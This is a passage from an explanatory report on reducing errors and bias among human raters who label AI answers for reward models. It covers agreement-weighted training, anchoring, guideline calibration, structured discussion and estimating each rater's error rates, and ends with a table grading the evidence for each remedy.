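Suppose the raters were surer about one comparison than about another. Let s₁ be the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers in the surer comparison, and s₂ the difference in the other. Standard training treats the comparisons separately, so differences of 2 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as 1 and 2. ResponseRank instead trains the model to maximize

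exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1).

This is 0.49 when s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, but 0.22 when the values are swapped. Training therefore favors a larger difference in the surer comparison. With one comparison, this reduces to the standard formula.

The researchers tested three measures of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowd workers judged each pair of answers. Using agreement among the four raters improved the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate test, by 3.0 percentage points over standard training. It also matched standard training with about 30% fewer comparisons. Using the raters' own statements of preference strength added 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

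Response time didn't help, although it was informative in the angled-bar experiment Xing analyzed. MultiPref's raters also had to justify their choices and rate several qualities, so their times measured more than the difficulty of choosing. A developer who wants useful response times probably needs to record the choice before asking raters for anything else.

The study did not report separate results for experts. The best method needs several raters per pair and could make shared errors worse. In the dose example, the two physicians agree on every pair, so the reward model would learn a large difference in favor of the withdrawn dose.

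### Recording a judgment before seeing another one

The rater can judge an answer before seeing an AI judge's grade or a colleague's label, so that the earlier verdict doesn't anchor their own. The interface saves the rater's judgment, then shows the other verdict and lets the rater revise. The developer keeps both versions to measure how often raters changed their judgment and, on verified answers, whether the revisions made it more accurate.

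The best evidence for having raters judge answers before they see advice comes from two experiments by Agudo and colleagues, in which wrong advice did more harm when people saw it first. The participants were not specialists. The procedure requires little beyond the time raters need to judge each answer themselves, but automated grading saves less if they have to do so for every answer.

*GANDR* (2026), a study of AI-written legal answers, used this kind of interface to check an AI judge. Two research collaborators scored 120 answers without seeing the judge's scores or which system had written each answer. Whenever the judge had given a 4, both collaborators gave a 5. If they had seen the 4 first, they might have accepted it, and the researchers would have missed the pattern. This is plausible but untested, because the study had no group that saw the scores.

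#### Revealing context in stages

Forensic scientists have proposed a stricter procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which Itiel Dror and colleagues described in 2015. A fingerprint examiner analyzes the crime-scene print and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner can then make limited changes to the first analysis but must document them. Information that isn't needed for the comparison, such as a confession, comes later or not at all.

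The evidence for staged disclosure comes largely from experiments on the effects of context, which had mixed results. These experiments make a bias plausible, but they don't measure how much the procedure improves accuracy in real cases.

When comparing two AI answers, a rater could first judge whether they are correct in plain formatting, then judge their presentation in the original formatting. This should reduce the influence of a professional layout, though it takes longer and doesn't remove cues in the wording.

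It would not help when the misleading information comes from the rater's own training. A physician who trusts the withdrawn guideline will prefer the old dose in any format. Asking the physician to write down the right dose before reading the answers could strengthen the belief in the old dose. Showing the current guideline first would be better, but it may not be enough, since the accountants who misapplied a new tax rule had just read it.

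### Arguing against the anchor

Sometimes raters have to see an earlier verdict, for example when they review automated grades. They can then list reasons why that verdict might be wrong before giving their own verdict.

In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tested this on 60 car mechanics and dealers, 51 of whom had more than ten years' experience. An experimenter posing as a customer brought a ten-year-old car to their workplaces and asked what it was worth. He told some that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 German marks, and others about 5,000. An independent expert had estimated that a dealer would buy it for 3,300 marks and sell it for 4,500. Half of the participants had to give reasons why the experimenter's figure might be wrong before they made their own estimates, and this reduced the figure's influence.

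Mussweiler and colleagues think an anchor works by bringing to mind facts that fit it. Someone who hears a high price thinks of the car's good points, and asking that person for counterarguments brings the bad points to mind. Other researchers had found that warning people about anchors, or offering a prize for accuracy, made little difference. If the explanation is right, these measures do little because they give people a reason to correct their estimate but no new facts to correct it with.

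This is unusually good evidence because the participants were experienced and had the car in front of them. But each of the four groups had only about 15 people, and a car's price is very different from the quality of an AI answer. The experimenter also told participants which figure to argue against, so the experiment doesn't show that experts would argue against a figure without being prompted.

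A rater who sees that an AI judge gave an answer a 4 could write one reason for a lower score and one for a higher one. Asking only for faults might lead the rater to reject grades that were right. Writing even two short reasons per answer would take a lot of time over thousands of answers, so developers may want to reserve this for cases where a mistake would be serious.

### Checking guidelines and practicing on shared examples

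Specialists can also disagree because they understand the instructions differently. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI models from the information company Thomson Reuters, recommends a procedure for preventing this.

The project team first checks the draft guidelines for eight common weaknesses, such as vague definitions, unclear scales and missing rules for unusual cases. Chen and colleagues cite a review that found at least one of these weaknesses in 77% of the human-evaluation guidelines it examined from language technology research. A language model can help draft the guidelines and later look for remaining problems, but people need to revise the draft between those two steps.

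Next, the specialists independently label a practice set that includes many unusual cases. They discuss their disagreements, and the team updates the guidelines. The specialists then label the full set alone and discuss only the items they disagree on. If two of them can't settle a case, a neutral expert decides.

Chen and colleagues say the procedure has worked well in practice but give no figures from before and after it. Rewriting unclear instructions, one part of the procedure, has better support, since Nakamura and colleagues agreed with each other far more after they rewrote one such set. Practice sessions can't settle every disagreement, since the three psychiatrists still differed widely after a 90-minute session. Given the expertise reversal effect, guidelines for specialists should probably focus on scoring rules and leave out explanations of the subject.

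Two of the recommendations could leave shared errors in place. Chen and colleagues advise giving raters only questions in their exact specialty, so that a cardiologist doesn't grade answers about cancer. That should improve accuracy, but specialists in the same narrow field are more likely to have learned the same mistakes. And if specialists discuss only disputed items, they will never revisit a mistake they all made, like the one the two physicians shared in the dose example.

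Practice can also push raters toward agreement that isn't warranted. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of whether AI models can apply content moderation rules, tried to avoid this. Its raters discussed their disagreements with an adjudicator to settle on common criteria, but they could still conclude that the rules did not decide a case. The researchers also excluded the practice cases, which the raters had already discussed, from their agreement figures.

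### Discussing disagreements

Discussion helps when one rater has noticed something the others missed and can point to it. But it can raise agreement while making labels less accurate.

Suppose three specialists answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree on 58% of questions, and their majority vote is right on 78%. If they instead discuss every question and always adopt the most senior member's view, they agree on 100% but are right on only 70%. A developer who measured only agreement would wrongly think that discussion had improved the labels.

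Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, observed that personalities could affect discussion when three sleep technologists met to review recordings. The technologists were classifying stages of sleep, a task on which two experts typically agree about 83% of the time. Jokes about colleagues' grading styles sometimes distracted the group, and the most dominant or seemingly most expert members sometimes swayed it. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* also mentions vocal leaders and confirmation bias as risks of expert panels.

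Schaekermann and colleagues therefore moved the discussion online and hid the experts' identities. Experts reviewed disputed cases one at a time, in rounds, and cited specific rules from the classification guidelines to support their decisions. They could also adjust how the recording was displayed, because some disagreements in the meeting had ended as soon as someone did so. For AI answers, the equivalent might be to check that both raters saw the whole conversation or opened the same source.

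The online study covered 36 experts and 4,543 disputed cases. The experts' backgrounds, the quality and presentation of the data, and the clarity of the guidelines all affected whether they disagreed at first and whether they later agreed. Discussion changed some measurements that doctors use to choose treatments. But the researchers wanted to understand disagreement, not improve accuracy, so the changes may not have made the measurements more accurate.

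Better evidence on accuracy comes from a 2016 study by Ryan Drapeau and colleagues, in which crowd workers exchanged written arguments about which facts a sentence expressed. Their answers became more accurate, as measured against a reference. Specialists may benefit less if they share a background and have no new arguments to offer each other.

Specialists' discussions can also help train other raters. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten eye-care professionals who weren't specialists received feedback on their mistakes, and some also saw how experts had argued about the cases. Those who saw the arguments understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better. Better understanding may lead to more accurate labels, but it isn't the same as accuracy.

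Developers should save each rater's label before the group discusses an item. On items with verified answers, they can then compare the majority vote of those labels with the group's final decision, and stop the discussions if they aren't improving accuracy.

### Estimating each rater's errors

A developer can also correct for raters' habits after collecting their labels. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates how often each rater gives each label to each kind of item, even when nobody knows the right answers.

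Suppose a strict physician passes 60% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, while a lenient physician passes 95% of good answers and 50% of bad ones. A pass from the strict physician multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 12 (0.60 / 0.05), compared with 1.9 from the lenient one. But a fail from the lenient physician divides those odds by 10. A majority vote would ignore these differences.

In practice, the developer doesn't know these rates. The method starts by treating the majority's labels as provisionally correct and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then weights the labels by those rates to get better estimates of the right answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Each rater must label many items, particularly on a five-point scale, which requires estimating 20 error rates per rater.

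The method assumes that raters err independently on items of the same kind, which is false when specialists share a mistake. In the dose example, it would estimate that the two physicians are always right and that each generalist is right only 30% of the time. The labels would fit equally well if the physicians were always wrong and each generalist were right 70% of the time. Deciding between these explanations requires outside information, and a few verified pairs would be enough.

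When raters differ only in severity, a simpler correction may work. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six people with legal training judged whether descriptions of AI systems complied with European Union law. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651. One rater's scores were 0.917 lower than the others' and another's were 0.600 higher, and removing both raters raised alpha to 0.786. Subtracting each rater's usual offset instead would keep the information in their scores, provided that the raters saw comparable cases. Neither removing raters nor subtracting offsets shows whether the strict rater was wrong.

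### Keeping individual labels and describing the raters

Many datasets contain only a majority vote or an average, so nobody can use them to estimate a rater's errors, check whether specialists and generalists differed, or treat agreement as a sign of a strong preference. ResponseRank's 3-point gain was possible only because MultiPref includes all four labels for each pair. Storing each rater's labels costs almost nothing, although developers should replace raters' names with codes.

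Developers should also say whom they hired, since Jha estimated that a different rater pool would usually change a ranking of ten models. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), for example, reports using 46 contractors with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents they graded and paying them $35 an hour. A separate team managed the contractors and could exclude them only for reasons unrelated to the two measures under comparison. The team excluded one person, and the paper reports that including that person's 14 reviews would have changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

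One permitted reason for excluding raters was low agreement with the others. This usually removes careless raters, but it could also remove the only specialist who has read the new guideline. If a study reports its results both with and without the excluded raters, readers can see whether the exclusions affected them.

### Remedies and the strength of their evidence

| Fault | Remedy | Evidence |
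|---|---|---|
| Specialists misjudge what users find clear | Specialists judge correctness, generalists judge clarity | Weak: no trial of the combined procedure |
| Specialists spend time on easy items | Send them uncertain or disputed items | Good for saving labels, but the trials treated experts as correct |
| Some raters are harsher than others | Use comparisons instead of scores | Sound in theory, but no gain in agreement among graduate students |
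| Choices don't show how much better an answer is | Train on agreement among raters | Moderate: a clear gain on one dataset of experts and crowd workers |
| An earlier verdict acts as an anchor | Record a judgment first, or argue against the anchor | Moderate: judging first helped nonspecialists, and counterarguments helped car experts |
| Raters interpret the guidelines differently | Check the guidelines, practice and revise them | Moderate for agreement, weak for accuracy |
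| Specialists disagree about particular answers | Discuss them anonymously and cite specific rules | Weak for specialists' accuracy, better for crowd workers' |
| Raters have different patterns of error | Estimate and correct for each pattern | Sound in theory if errors are independent |
| Specialists share a mistaken belief | Provide current references and include verified answers | Verified answers can reveal the error, but it is unclear how well references correct it |
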